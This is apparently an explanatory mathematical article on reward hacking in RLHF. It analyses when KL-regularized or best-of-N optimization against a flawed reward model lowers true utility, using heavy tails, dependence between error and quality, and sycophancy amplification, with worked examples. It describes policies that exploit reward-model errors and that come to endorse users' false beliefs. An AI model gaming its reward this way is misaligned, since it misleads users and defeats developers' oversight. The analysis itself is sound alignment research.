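# When reward error works against true utility in KL-regularized optimization

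## Proxy rewards, the KL penalty and where the theorems assume independence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. Developers start with a model that already writes fluent text, called the base policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and a language model's actions are its possible responses to a prompt. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a person would choose. The reward model gives each response a score, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

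That number is only a proxy for what the developers want. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, list several ways for error to get in: inputs that happen to fool the reward model, choices about who does the annotating and under what guidelines, and plain disagreement. In two well-known RLHF projects, annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. To keep track of the error, write

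U = V + X,

where U is the proxy reward, V is the true utility (how good the response really is by the standard the designers care about) and X is the reward error. The equation assumes nothing, because X is simply U − V and any reward model at all fits it. Assumptions enter with claims about how X behaves. The one that matters most here is independence: across the responses that the base policy produces, knowing a response's error gives no information about its quality.

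### The KL penalty and the tilted policy

If training maximized expected reward and nothing else, the best policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward model. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the base policy π₀. The usual measure of movement is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence,

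KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

summed over all responses y and expressed in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies agree, and large when π often gives responses that π₀ almost never gave. Training then maximizes

E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where the KL coefficient β sets the price of one nat in units of reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe the penalty's main purpose as damage control. The reward model learned from a certain range of text, and the penalty keeps the policy close to that range, where the errors ought to be small.

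The objective has an exact solution. Multiply each response's base probability by exp(U/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities again sum to one:

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(λU(y)) / Z, with λ = 1/β.

Writing the objective in terms of π* confirms that π* is optimal. For any policy π, the objective equals β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). Only the KL divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum, zero, when π = π*. This operation is called exponential tilting, and λ is the optimization strength, so a smaller penalty means a larger λ and a steeper tilt. Theorems about the optimal policy are statements about this formula, which actual training only approximates.

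Suppose a prompt has just three possible answers, with these scores and probabilities:

| Answer | Proxy reward U | Base probability | Probability at λ = 1 | Probability at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.86 |

At λ = 1 the unnormalized weights are 0.60, 0.30·e ≈ 0.82 and 0.10·e² ≈ 0.74, which sum to Z ≈ 2.15. Mean proxy reward rises from 0.50 to 1.06, and the KL divergence is 0.30 nats. At λ = 3 the mean reaches 1.85 and the divergence is 1.69 nats. The calculation doesn't use true utility, so answer C gains the same probability whether it is the best of the three or the worst.

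### Heavy tails: unlimited reward for almost no KL

The tail of a distribution is the probability it assigns to extreme values, and F̄(x) is the probability of exceeding x. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if exp(tx)·F̄(x) goes to infinity for every t > 0, and light-tailed otherwise. A heavy tail therefore shrinks more slowly than every exponential. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while lognormal and power-law distributions are heavy-tailed. For example, a score above 100 has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ if F̄(x) = exp(−x), which is light-tailed, but about 1 in 22,000 if F̄(x) = exp(−√x), which is heavy-tailed. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a family of tails of roughly the form exp(−x^θ), where θ = 2 gives normal-like tails, θ = 1 gives exponential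 tails and any θ below 1 gives heavy tails.

A KL penalty does not limit the mean reward when rewards are heavy-tailed. Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues shows that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution, any target mean, however high, and any KL budget, however small, there is another distribution that reaches the target while its KL divergence from the original stays within the budget.

The construction scales up the part of the distribution above a high threshold t until that part has probability c/t. Each of those outcomes is worth more than t, so they add at least about c to the mean. The KL divergence from the original distribution is at most about (c/t)·(−log F̄(t)). With a heavy tail, −log F̄(t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises, while the gain in the mean stays at c. For example, a distribution with the tail exp(−√x) has a mean of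 2. With c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the new distribution exceeds a million once in 100,000 draws, its mean is about 12, and the KL divergence is at most 0.01 nats.

This cannot happen when the tail is light. By Theorem 2, a bounded KL divergence then allows only a bounded change in the mean, and the change goes to zero as the divergence does. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the same 0.01 nats can raise the mean by at most about 0.15.

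Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tail result from distributions of numbers to language models, which write one token at a time. The extension works because, in RLHF, appending a token is deterministic and the reward depends only on the finished text. One can therefore reweight whole responses by a factor that depends only on their reward, then derive the token-by-token policy that produces the reweighted distribution.

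Corollary 1 combines Theorems 2 and 3. If true utility V is light-tailed and reward error X makes the proxy reward U heavy-tailed, then there are policies whose KL divergence from the base policy approaches zero, whose expected proxy reward goes to infinity, and whose expected true utility approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. The argument doesn't require V and X to be independent, because Theorem 3 concerns only the distribution of U, and Theorem 2, applied here to utility, concerns only the distribution of V. The corollary gives only an upper bound on the limit of expected utility. Finding how far utility can fall as KL approaches zero takes a separate calculation.

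These results concern which policies exist. With a heavy-tailed reward, the penalized objective has no maximum, and the resulting policy depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL will both grow, which would allow true utility to grow too. They are more worried about setups that hold KL at a fixed target, and they built one. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, using a reward model to stand in for true utility and adding an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" occurred. An automatic controller adjusted the penalty towards a KL target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many instances of "the". Later, the proxy reward passed a billion and the word dominated the output. They say that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

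Zhang and colleagues produced a milder version of this by raising a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. This stretches the tail but preserves the ranking of every pair of responses. In training with a KL penalty, the stretched proxy reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model not used in training rose and then collapsed.

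### What independence adds

Theorem 4 of *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives conditions under which weakening the KL penalty is safe and even desirable. If V and X are both light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, then the optimal policy's expected true utility goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The printed statement omits one further condition, that V and X are independent, which appears in the heading above the theorem and in the later discussion of limitations.

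The missing word carries the result. Suppose V and X are independent under the base policy, with densities p(v) and q(x), so that their joint density is p(v)·q(x). Since exp(λ(v + x)) = exp(λv)·exp(λx), the tilted density splits the same way:

[p(v)·exp(λv)/Z_V] · [q(x)·exp(λx)/Z_X].

The first factor no longer contains the error, so true utility is tilted by exp(λV), just as it would be with a perfect reward model. Tilting a quantity by its own exponential can only raise its mean. However, the error uses up KL divergence without adding true utility. Let V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the error X be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. At λ = 2, the mean of V rises to 2 and the mean of X rises to 8, with a total KL divergence of 10 nats. Four fifths of the increase in proxy reward is therefore error, and a perfect reward model would have produced the same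 gain in true utility with only 2 nats.

The calculation requires the averages of exp(λV) and exp(λX) to be finite. This holds for every λ when V and X are normally distributed. If either has an exponential distribution with mean 1, however, its average becomes infinite once λ reaches 1, even though that distribution counts as light-tailed. Strictly, the limit in Theorem 4 therefore requires upper tails thinner than those of every exponential distribution.

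Without independence, X can equal −2V. The proxy is then U = V − 2V = −V, so the reward model ranks responses in reverse order of true utility. If V is again normal with standard deviation 1, then X is normal with standard deviation 2, V has no upper limit, U is continuous, and every printed condition of Theorem 4 holds. The tilt multiplies probabilities by exp(−λV), which shifts the mean of V to −λ, so true utility falls without limit as β goes to zero. The proof fails at the step that assumes responses with above-median proxy reward have at least average true utility. Independence would guarantee this, but it is false when X = −2V.

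V has the same distribution in both examples, and so does X, but at λ = 2 true utility has risen by 2 units under one policy and fallen by 2 under the other. Measuring the two tails separately could not distinguish the examples.

The first test would expose a reward model that inverted everything. The counterexample still matters because it is the extreme case of a more plausible failure, in which the reward model is right about ordinary responses but wrong about the ones it scores highest.

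Theorems 5 and 6 replace the KL penalty with a cruder kind of optimization, which keeps only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold and then raises the threshold. Both theorems explicitly assume that the error X and the true utility V are independent. Theorem 5 also assumes that X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and that its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's. Under these assumptions, the expected true utility of the remaining responses returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. Theorem 6 instead assumes that the tail of X is thinner than any exponential, and expected true utility then goes to infinity for any V with a finite mean and no upper limit.

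Kwa and colleagues checked both results on synthetic numbers using best-of-N, which draws N samples and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They took N up to 65,536 and drew V and X independently. With normal error, true utility rose steadily with N. With lognormal or Student-t error, it usually peaked around N = 100 to 1,000 and then declined. With error from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, true utility never rose significantly above zero.

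### The evidence on real reward models

Whether RLHF meets the conditions for safety in these theorems is partly an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues tested the condition on tails in two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. Starling's scores on 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic base policy, also looked approximately normal.

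Random sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so they used an adversarial optimizer to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, against a base average of 0.33, and Llama assigned it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise mean reward by only about 0.02, whereas the gains in Theorem 1 require almost no KL divergence.

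A model with a finite context window has finitely many inputs, so its scores cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The practical issue is whether a heavy-tailed curve fits them well over the range that exists. The search also covered only a tiny part of the space of token sequences. Zhang and colleagues also describe widely used open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on prompts like those the models were built for, but they found heavier tails when an attacker searched directly for token patterns that inflate the score. Finally, the measurements are of U, and a light-tailed U suggests a light-tailed X but doesn't prove it, because two heavy tails could cancel. Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely.

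The larger gap is that a histogram of U doesn't show whether error and true utility are dependent. U is normal in both normal examples above, though one produces a gain and the other a loss. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence "seems to be violated in practice" and that the intuitively obvious ways to weaken the assumption make the theorems false. In a footnote, they construct a case where the result fails even though the error averages zero at every level of true utility.

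Kwa and colleagues also have reason to suspect that error and true utility are dependent. Experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023 had shown overoptimization, in which true utility falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. This should not have happened if the error was light-tailed and independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues think dependence explains the result, since a policy that pursues high error may activate features in the reward model that are undesirable by the true standard. They leave open two other explanations, that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models, or that the reward models in the 2023 experiments had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones. If their preferred explanation is right, the paper's most reassuring theorem does not apply to the best-known experiments on overoptimization, because it assumes independence.

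### Zero gain and actual harm

The name "catastrophic Goodhart" refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It also echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the standard machine-learning term for a network losing its skill at an old task when it learns a new one. A network that has forgotten a task does it about as badly as one that never learned it. Similarly, catastrophic Goodhart means that a policy gets an enormous proxy reward but no more true utility than the base policy, not that it causes a global catastrophe.

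Zero gain can still be a serious failure when RLHF was supposed to fix an unsafe base policy, but it leaves users with roughly what they would have had without RLHF. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines the cases without assuming independence. In its strong case, the goal falls toward its minimum as the proxy rises. It adds a benign case, which includes independent normal V and X, where the proxy stops being informative among the highest scores but the goal keeps rising.

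If true utility V and reward error X are independent, a higher V always makes a high proxy reward U more likely, so any rule that favours responses purely for their high U will leave average true utility at or above where it started. Theorems that assume independence can therefore distinguish a gain in true utility from no gain, but they exclude the strong case, in which optimization lowers it.

When reward error and true utility are not independent, optimization can lower true utility even in a small example. If the three answers in the earlier table have true utilities of 0, 1 and −1, then A and B have no reward error, and C, which misleads the reader but has the highest proxy reward, has an error of 3. Average true utility falls from 0.20 under the base policy to 0.04 at λ = 1 and −0.73 at λ = 3. With only three possible scores there is no heavy tail, and the KL divergence at λ = 3 is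 under 2 nats. The loss occurs entirely because the answer with the highest proxy reward has the lowest true utility. The covariance between true utility and proxy reward determines when the loss begins.

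## The exact condition under which more optimization lowers true utility

In the three-answer example, true utility falls as soon as optimization begins. A short derivation gives the general rule for when this happens.

Write E₀ for an average over the base policy's responses and E_λ for an average over the tilted policy's. The tilted policy weights each response by exp(λU), so its mean true utility is

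E_λ[V] = E₀[V·exp(λU)] / E₀[exp(λU)].

Now raise λ slightly. Differentiating exp(λU) with respect to λ multiplies it by U, in the numerator and the denominator alike, and the quotient rule gives

dE_λ[V]/dλ = E_λ[VU] − E_λ[V]·E_λ[U] = Cov_λ(V, U).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this as a lemma for any bounded property of a response. Since U = V + X, the covariance splits into two parts:

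Cov_λ(V, U) = Var_λ(V) + Cov_λ(V, X).

The variance is never negative. More optimization therefore lowers true utility exactly when

Cov_λ(V, X) < −Var_λ(V).

More optimization lowers true utility only when the negative dependence is this strong. Dividing both sides by Var_λ(V) turns the left side into the slope of the best straight line for predicting error from true utility. That slope must be below −1, so each extra point of true utility must come with more than one point of underrating on average. If the underrating is only half a point, better responses still tend to score higher, and optimization still favours them. The magnitude of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so harm also requires the error to vary more than true utility does.

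The three answers are exactly on the boundary under the base policy, where Var(V) = 0.36 and Cov(V, X) = −0.36 sum to zero. As soon as λ is positive, the misleading answer C gains probability and the sum becomes negative. At λ = 1, the sum is 0.72 − 1.07 = −0.35.

The variance and covariance in this condition are computed under the current tilted policy, so measurements on the base policy's responses show only whether the first small step raises true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a common definition of reward hacking: the proxy correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, but a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. For exponential tilting on a single prompt, a positive correlation under the base policy guarantees that the first small step raises true reward. Hacking in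 this sense therefore requires the covariance between the proxy and the true reward to turn negative later, as the policy shifts toward higher-scoring responses.

A stronger KL penalty can stop optimization before the covariance turns negative, but it cannot make the first step increase true utility if the covariance is negative from the start. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) applies the same derivative to the probability that a tilted distribution assigns to a set of hard cases. A weaker tilt slows the shift of probability into that set, but it is not guaranteed to stop the shift without some information about which cases are hard.

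### The total change from the base policy

The derivative answers whether a little more optimization would lower true utility. Whether optimization has already pushed true utility below the base policy's level is a separate matter, because utility that has passed its peak can be falling and still be above where it started. Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues covers the total change. Their β is the optimization strength, λ in the notation used here. For any bounded property g of a response,

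E_λ[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀(g, exp(λU)) / Z, with Z = E₀[exp(λU)].

The proof only requires putting the two averages over the common denominator Z. If V is bounded, we can set g = V. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) states the identity in that form, for the gain in true reward from tilting towards a surrogate. The covariance is under the base policy, but it involves exp(λU) instead of U. At λ = 3, two extra points of proxy reward multiply a response's weight by about 400, so a few high-scoring responses can determine the covariance's sign. In the three-answer example at λ = 3, the formula gives a change of −0.93.

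The theorem becomes simpler for a harmful trait that a response either has or lacks, such as endorsing a user's false belief. Let p be the trait's probability under the base policy, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(λU) among responses with and without it. Corollary 2 of Shapira and colleagues is

P_λ(trait) − p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Optimization multiplies the odds of the trait by m₁/m₀, so the trait becomes more common exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. Suppose a base policy endorses the false belief 20% of the time, and endorsing it always earns one more point than correcting it. The odds start at 0.25 and are multiplied by exp(λ), so the endorsement rate rises to 40% at λ = 1 and 83% at λ = 3. True utility need not fall by the same proportion, or at all, if the responses improve enough in other ways.

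Shapira and colleagues infer from the factor p(1 − p) that amplification nearly vanishes when the base policy is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes. This holds for weak optimization, but the protection weakens as λ grows. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a model with one good output and many rare bad ones. The good output has a true utility and proxy reward of 0, while each bad output has true utility −1 and a positive proxy reward, γ. If γ = 1 and the base policy produces a bad output once in 1,000 responses, the proxy's mean squared error is only 0.004, so it looks accurate on samples from the base policy. At λ = 1, bad outputs still make up less than 0.3% of responses. At λ ≈ 6.9, they make up half, and the KL divergence from the base policy is about 2.8 nats.

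The condition for harm holds at every λ in this model because X = −2V, and so Cov(V, X) = −2Var(V). But the rate at which true utility falls changes, from about 0.001 per unit of λ at the start to 0.25 when half the outputs are bad. An experimenter who tried only weak optimization would probably miss the loss.

#### Weak optimization and many prompts

Theorem 2 of Shapira and colleagues concerns small values of λ. If the per-prompt covariance between a trait and the proxy reward U under the base policy is positive on average across prompts, any sufficiently weak optimization makes the trait more common. Using −V as the trait shows that weak optimization lowers true utility V if the average covariance between V and U is negative. For a yes/no trait and a single prompt, the covariance is positive whenever responses with the trait have a higher mean score than those without it, as agreeing responses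 might if raters preferred agreement. The theorem gives no numerical threshold for "sufficiently weak", and Shapira and colleagues warn that rare responses with very high scores can reverse the effect at larger λ.

The order of averaging matters when checking a reward model. Suppose its scores are high on easy prompts, where most responses are good, and low on hard prompts, where most are bad. Pooling the prompts could then show a strong positive correlation between score and quality, even if the scores ranked the responses to each prompt backwards. In that case, optimization would lower true utility on every prompt, because the tilt only shifts probability among responses to the same prompt.

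A similar identity holds for best-of-N. If there are no ties, Theorem 3 of Shapira and colleagues gives the change in any bounded g as N·Cov₀(g, F(U)^(N−1)), where F(U) is the fraction of base responses that score no higher. This change depends only on how the reward ranks responses, so stretching the reward scale changes the KL-regularized optimum but not best-of-N.

#### How large a penalty would cancel the effect

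The odds formula also gives the correction that Shapira and colleagues propose. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of every response with the trait divides m₁ by exp(λ × penalty). The trait returns to its base rate when the penalty equals log(m₁/m₀)/λ, which is one point in the example of false beliefs. They prove that, of all policies that do not increase the trait, this one is closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected optimum. The method needs a detector for the trait, and they caution that optimization could exploit the detector's errors.

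### A worked case with normal distributions

Let V and X be jointly normal with standard deviations 1 and 2, as in the earlier example, but let them have correlation r. Then

- Cov(V, X) = r × 1 × 2 = 2r
- Cov(V, U) = Var(V) + Cov(V, X) = 1 + 2r
- Var(U) = 1 + 4 + 2 × 2r = 5 + 4r.

Exponential tilting moves the means of a joint normal distribution but leaves its variances and covariances alone. The rate of change of true utility is therefore the same at every λ, and the total change is

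E_λ[V] − E₀[V] = λ(1 + 2r).

The KL divergence follows from a similar derivative. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves, for bounded scores, that the tilted policy's KL divergence grows at the rate λ·Var_λ(U). The same calculation works for normal scores, where the variance is constant, and integrating from zero gives

KL = ½λ²(5 + 4r).

Setting this to 16 nats gives λ = √(32/(5 + 4r)). For example, at r = −0.75, Var(U) = 2, so λ = √16 = 4, and true utility changes by 4 × (1 − 1.5) = −2.

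| Correlation of V and X | Cov(V, U) | Var(U) | λ at 16 nats | Change in E[V] | Change in E[U] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5 | 2.53 | +2.5 | +12.6 |
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.83 | +1.4 | +11.3 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 3 | 3.27 | 0 | +9.8 |
| −0.75 | −0.5 | 2 | 4.00 | −2.0 | +8.0 |

A correlation of −0.25 removes a little under half of the gain. The gain falls to zero at a correlation of −0.5, which is minus the ratio of utility's standard deviation to the error's. If the error's standard deviation were 10 instead of 2, a correlation of −0.1 would cancel the gain, so mild negative dependence is safe only when the error is not too large.

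Proxy reward rises in every row, and a developer who saw only U and the KL divergence would have no direct sign that the last case was doing damage. The general formula for normal distributions is

change in E[V] = √(2·KL) × SD(V) × Corr(V, U).

The loss is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so quartering the divergence halves the loss. In the last row, the loss at 4 nats would be 1 instead of 2.

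In the normal case, the covariance never changes with λ, so measurements on the base policy are enough to predict the effect of any amount of optimization. For language-model rewards, the covariance may change with λ.

### When dependence matters for light tails

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption. They conclude that when the goal and the error both have light tails, Goodhart's effect stays benign even if the two are dependent, meaning that the goal still rises. This seems to conflict with the last row of the table.

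Unlike KL-regularized training, their setting represents optimization by keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold m, then letting m grow. Their results use M = G + ξ, where M is the proxy, G the goal and ξ the error, which correspond to U, V and X. The section that introduces the model instead has G = M + ξ, which reverses the sign of the error and therefore of its covariance with the goal.

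For normal distributions centred on zero, with a = Var(V), b = Var(X) and c = Cov(V, X), they find that

E[V | U > m] ≈ m·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

for large m. The denominator is Var(U), which is positive. The numerator is Var(V) + Cov(V, X), the same sum that decides the effect of exponential tilting. This agreement has a simple explanation. Tilting and thresholding both reweight responses according to U alone, and for normal distributions the mean of V is a straight-line function of U. Any such reweighting that raises the mean of U therefore moves the mean of V in the direction of the line.

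The lemma in the main text assumes a > b, meaning that true utility varies more than the error. This assumption guarantees the benign result because c is at least −√(ab), which is greater than −a when a > b, so the numerator is positive. The appendix restates the lemma without the assumption, and the summary of results lists the light-tailed case as benign with no condition on the variances.

Without the assumption, the coefficient can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, as in the last row of the table, it is (1 − 1.5)/(1 + 4 − 3) = −0.25. As the threshold rises, the goal goes to minus infinity, which Majka and El-Mhamdi define as the strong case. Both distributions are normal, so heavy tails don't cause the harm. The correlation between V and U among the highest scores still goes to zero, as their Theorem 3.1 implies, but from below. A correlation near zero among the highest scores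 is therefore compatible with either a very large gain or a very large loss.

#### Why mild negative dependence can help at a given score

Majka and El-Mhamdi also observe that a negative covariance can raise expected true utility. If good responses tend to be underrated, one that still gets a high score must be good enough to make up for the underrating, so its expected true utility is higher than it would be at the same score if the error were independent.

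This holds only when V varies more than X. The derivative of the coefficient with respect to c is (b − a)/(a + b + 2c)², so a more negative covariance raises the coefficient if a > b and lowers it if a < b. The table below compares the two cases.

| Correlation of V and X | Mean V at a score of 8, SDs 1 (V) and 2 (X) | Mean V at a score of 8, SDs 2 (V) and 1 (X) | Change in E[V] at 16 nats, SDs 2 (V) and 1 (X) |
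|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 6.4 | +10.1 |
| −0.25 | 1.0 | 7.0 | +9.9 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 8.0 | +9.8 |
| −0.75 | −2.0 | 10.0 | +10.0 |

The final column shows that the benefit of negative dependence appears when responses are compared at the same proxy score, but not when training is limited by KL divergence. When error partly cancels true utility, the proxy's scores bunch together, so a score of 8 is rarer and takes more KL divergence to reach. At a fixed 16 nats, negative dependence doesn't raise true utility in any of these rows, and lowers it only slightly.

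### Weak and strong Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish weak from strong Goodhart by the correlation between the goal and the measure among the top-scoring fraction α of options. As α shrinks, Goodhart is weak if this correlation is near zero and strong if it is negative.

In the simplest weak example, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is independent and exponentially distributed. Once the threshold is above 1, every option needs a positive error to clear it. Because the error is exponential, raising the threshold further removes the same fraction of options at every goal value, so the mix of goals among the remaining options does not change. With a mean error of 1, the average goal rises from 0.50 to 0.58 and stays there.

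If the independent error instead has a power-law tail, score and goal become negatively correlated among the options above the threshold. An option with a lower goal value needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and the larger the error needed, the further the actual error exceeds it on average. The highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worse options. As the threshold rises, the average goal value climbs, then falls back to what it would be without selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count this as strong Goodhart because further optimization harms the goal. Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions it is weak, because the strong case requires the goal value to approach its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the strong regime as having a negative correlation and a falling goal value, which fits the power-law example but leaves open how far the value falls.

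Expected true utility can fall without limit when the error depends on the goal. In Theorem 6 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the goal V is at most zero, with an exponential tail of bad outcomes. The error X has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, so Cov(V, X) = 0 and the goal's covariance with the score U = V + X is Var(V), which is positive. Only the thickness of the error's tail varies with the goal. The tail follows a power law whose exponent is 5 for the best outcomes and approaches 4 for the worst, and a smaller exponent means a thicker tail. Extreme scores therefore come mainly from terrible outcomes, and the expected goal goes to minus infinity as the score threshold rises, even though the error and the goal are uncorrelated.

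#### An exponential goal with a heavy-tailed error

Majka and El-Mhamdi's own example of the strong case has a clearer mechanism. The goal V is exponential with mean 1, so its minimum is 0. Given V, the probability that the error exceeds x is

exp(−V·[(x/η)^(b−1) − 1]) for x above η,

where η is the smallest possible error and b now stands for the shape of the tail. When V is large, this probability shrinks quickly, and when V is near zero, enormous errors are common. Averaging over V gives a power law, (η/x)^(b−1).

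The highest scores come almost entirely from the error, because a power law eventually dwarfs an exponential tail. Knowing that the error exceeds a large x leaves V exponential, but with its mean reduced from 1 to (η/x)^(b−1). Majka and El-Mhamdi accordingly prove that

E[V | U > m] ≈ (η/m)^(b−1),

which goes to zero as m rises. With η = 1, b = 3 and a threshold of 100, the mean true utility of the remaining responses is about 1/10,000. With b = 5 it is about 1/100,000,000. They emphasize this second comparison, in which the lighter-tailed error destroys the goal faster.

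The comparison depends on measuring optimization by the raw threshold. In this example, the fraction of responses that clear a high threshold is about (η/m)^(b−1), and so is their mean true utility. Selecting a small enough top fraction α therefore gives a mean true utility of about α, whatever the shape of the tail. The KL divergence from this selection is log(1/α), which is 9.2 nats for one response in 10,000 and 18.4 nats for one in 100 million. At the same KL divergence, in the far tail, the lighter-tailed error lowers true utility no more than the heavier-tailed one.

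The example shows that the average relationship between true utility and proxy reward can reveal little about the top-scoring responses. With b = 5 and η = 1, Cov(V, X) under the base policy is −0.19, well above the −1 (minus the variance of V) below which optimization starts to do harm. True utility and proxy reward have a correlation of 0.88 across the base policy's responses, yet the top-scoring responses have almost no true utility. The example does not carry over directly to the KL-regularized objective, because that objective has no maximum when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed.

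## Proxies that are right on average and wrong at the highest scores

In the last example, a proxy with a heavy-tailed reward was accurate on average but failed among its highest scores. The same failure can occur when rewards are bounded, and so can a worse one, in which the top-scoring responses do harm.

### True utility at each score

Exponential tilting gives responses with the same score the same multiplier, so it changes how often each score occurs but not the relative probabilities of responses at that score. If 30% of the base policy's responses at a score of 2 are misleading, then 30% of the tilted policy's responses at that score are misleading too, whatever the value of λ.

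Let m(u) be the base policy's mean true utility among responses that score u:

m(u) = E₀[V | U = u].

The tilted policy's mean true utility is then an average of m over the scores that the tilted policy produces:

E_λ[V] = Σ P_λ(U = u)·m(u).

If m rises over the whole range of scores, the covariance that determines the effect of further optimization is never negative, so more optimization never lowers true utility. If m rises over the common scores and drops at the highest ones, optimization raises true utility at first and later lowers it. With finitely many scores, nearly all the probability eventually falls on the highest one, and E_λ[V] approaches m at that score. With a continuous, bounded range of scores and bounded true utility, E_λ[V] approaches the limit of m at the top of the range, if that limit exists.

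### A misleading answer once in a thousand

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

| Answer | Base probability | Proxy reward U | True utility V | Reward error X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.399 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Misleading | 0.001 | 2 | −5 | 7 |

The proxy is exactly right about 999 in 1,000 responses, and its correlation with true utility under the base policy is 0.91. A developer who checked 1,000 samples would have a 37% chance of never seeing the misleading answer, in which case the reward model would look perfect.

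Tilting gives the three answers weights of 0.600, 0.399·e^λ and 0.001·e^(2λ), so

E_λ[V] = (0.399·e^λ − 0.005·e^(2λ)) / (0.600 + 0.399·e^λ + 0.001·e^(2λ)).

| λ | Probability of the misleading answer | E[U] | E[V] | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 2.2 | 0.019 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
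| 4 | 0.12 | 1.09 | 0.27 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 1.26 | −0.62 | 1.90 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.88 | −4.29 | 5.84 |

At first, the tilt mostly replaces plain answers with good ones. True utility peaks at λ ≈ 2.18, when the misleading answer still makes up less than 2% of responses. After that, few plain answers remain to replace, and the misleading answer's weight, e^(2λ), keeps outgrowing the good answer's, e^λ. True utility returns to its starting level at λ ≈ 3.78 and approaches −5 as λ increases further, while proxy reward rises in every row of the table.

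The proxy reward stays between 0 and 2 and the error never exceeds 7, so no heavy tail is involved. Clipping the proxy reward at 1 would still help. The misleading answer would then tie with the good ones, and mean true utility would be 0.985 even under the strongest optimization. But the developer would have to know that scores above 1 are untrustworthy, and the base policy's samples would contain almost no evidence of this.

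### Best-of-N on the same example

Best-of-N also treats responses with equal scores alike, so its mean true utility is another weighted average of m(u). In the example, the misleading answer wins whenever it appears among the N samples, and a plain answer wins only if all N are plain. This gives

E[V] = 6·0.999^N − 0.6^N − 5.

Under best-of-N, true utility peaks at 0.94 when N = 9. It drops below its starting level at N = 107 and below zero at N = 183, and it reaches −2.8 at N = 1,000. The peak is higher than the 0.75 under tilting because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so drawing N samples can raise the misleading answer's probability at most N-fold, however high its score.

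Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study the general case in *Whether or Where?*. Let q be the fraction of the base policy's responses that score lower than a given response. If there are no ties, best-of-N picks a response at position q with density N·q^(N−1). At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of the base distribution 47% of the time. Gui and colleagues also prove that if two proxies have the same curve m except in the top fraction δ, their best-of-N results differ by at most N·δ times the range of true utility. A test with small N therefore can't detect a defect that is much rarer than 1 in N.

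### Which mistakes at the top do harm

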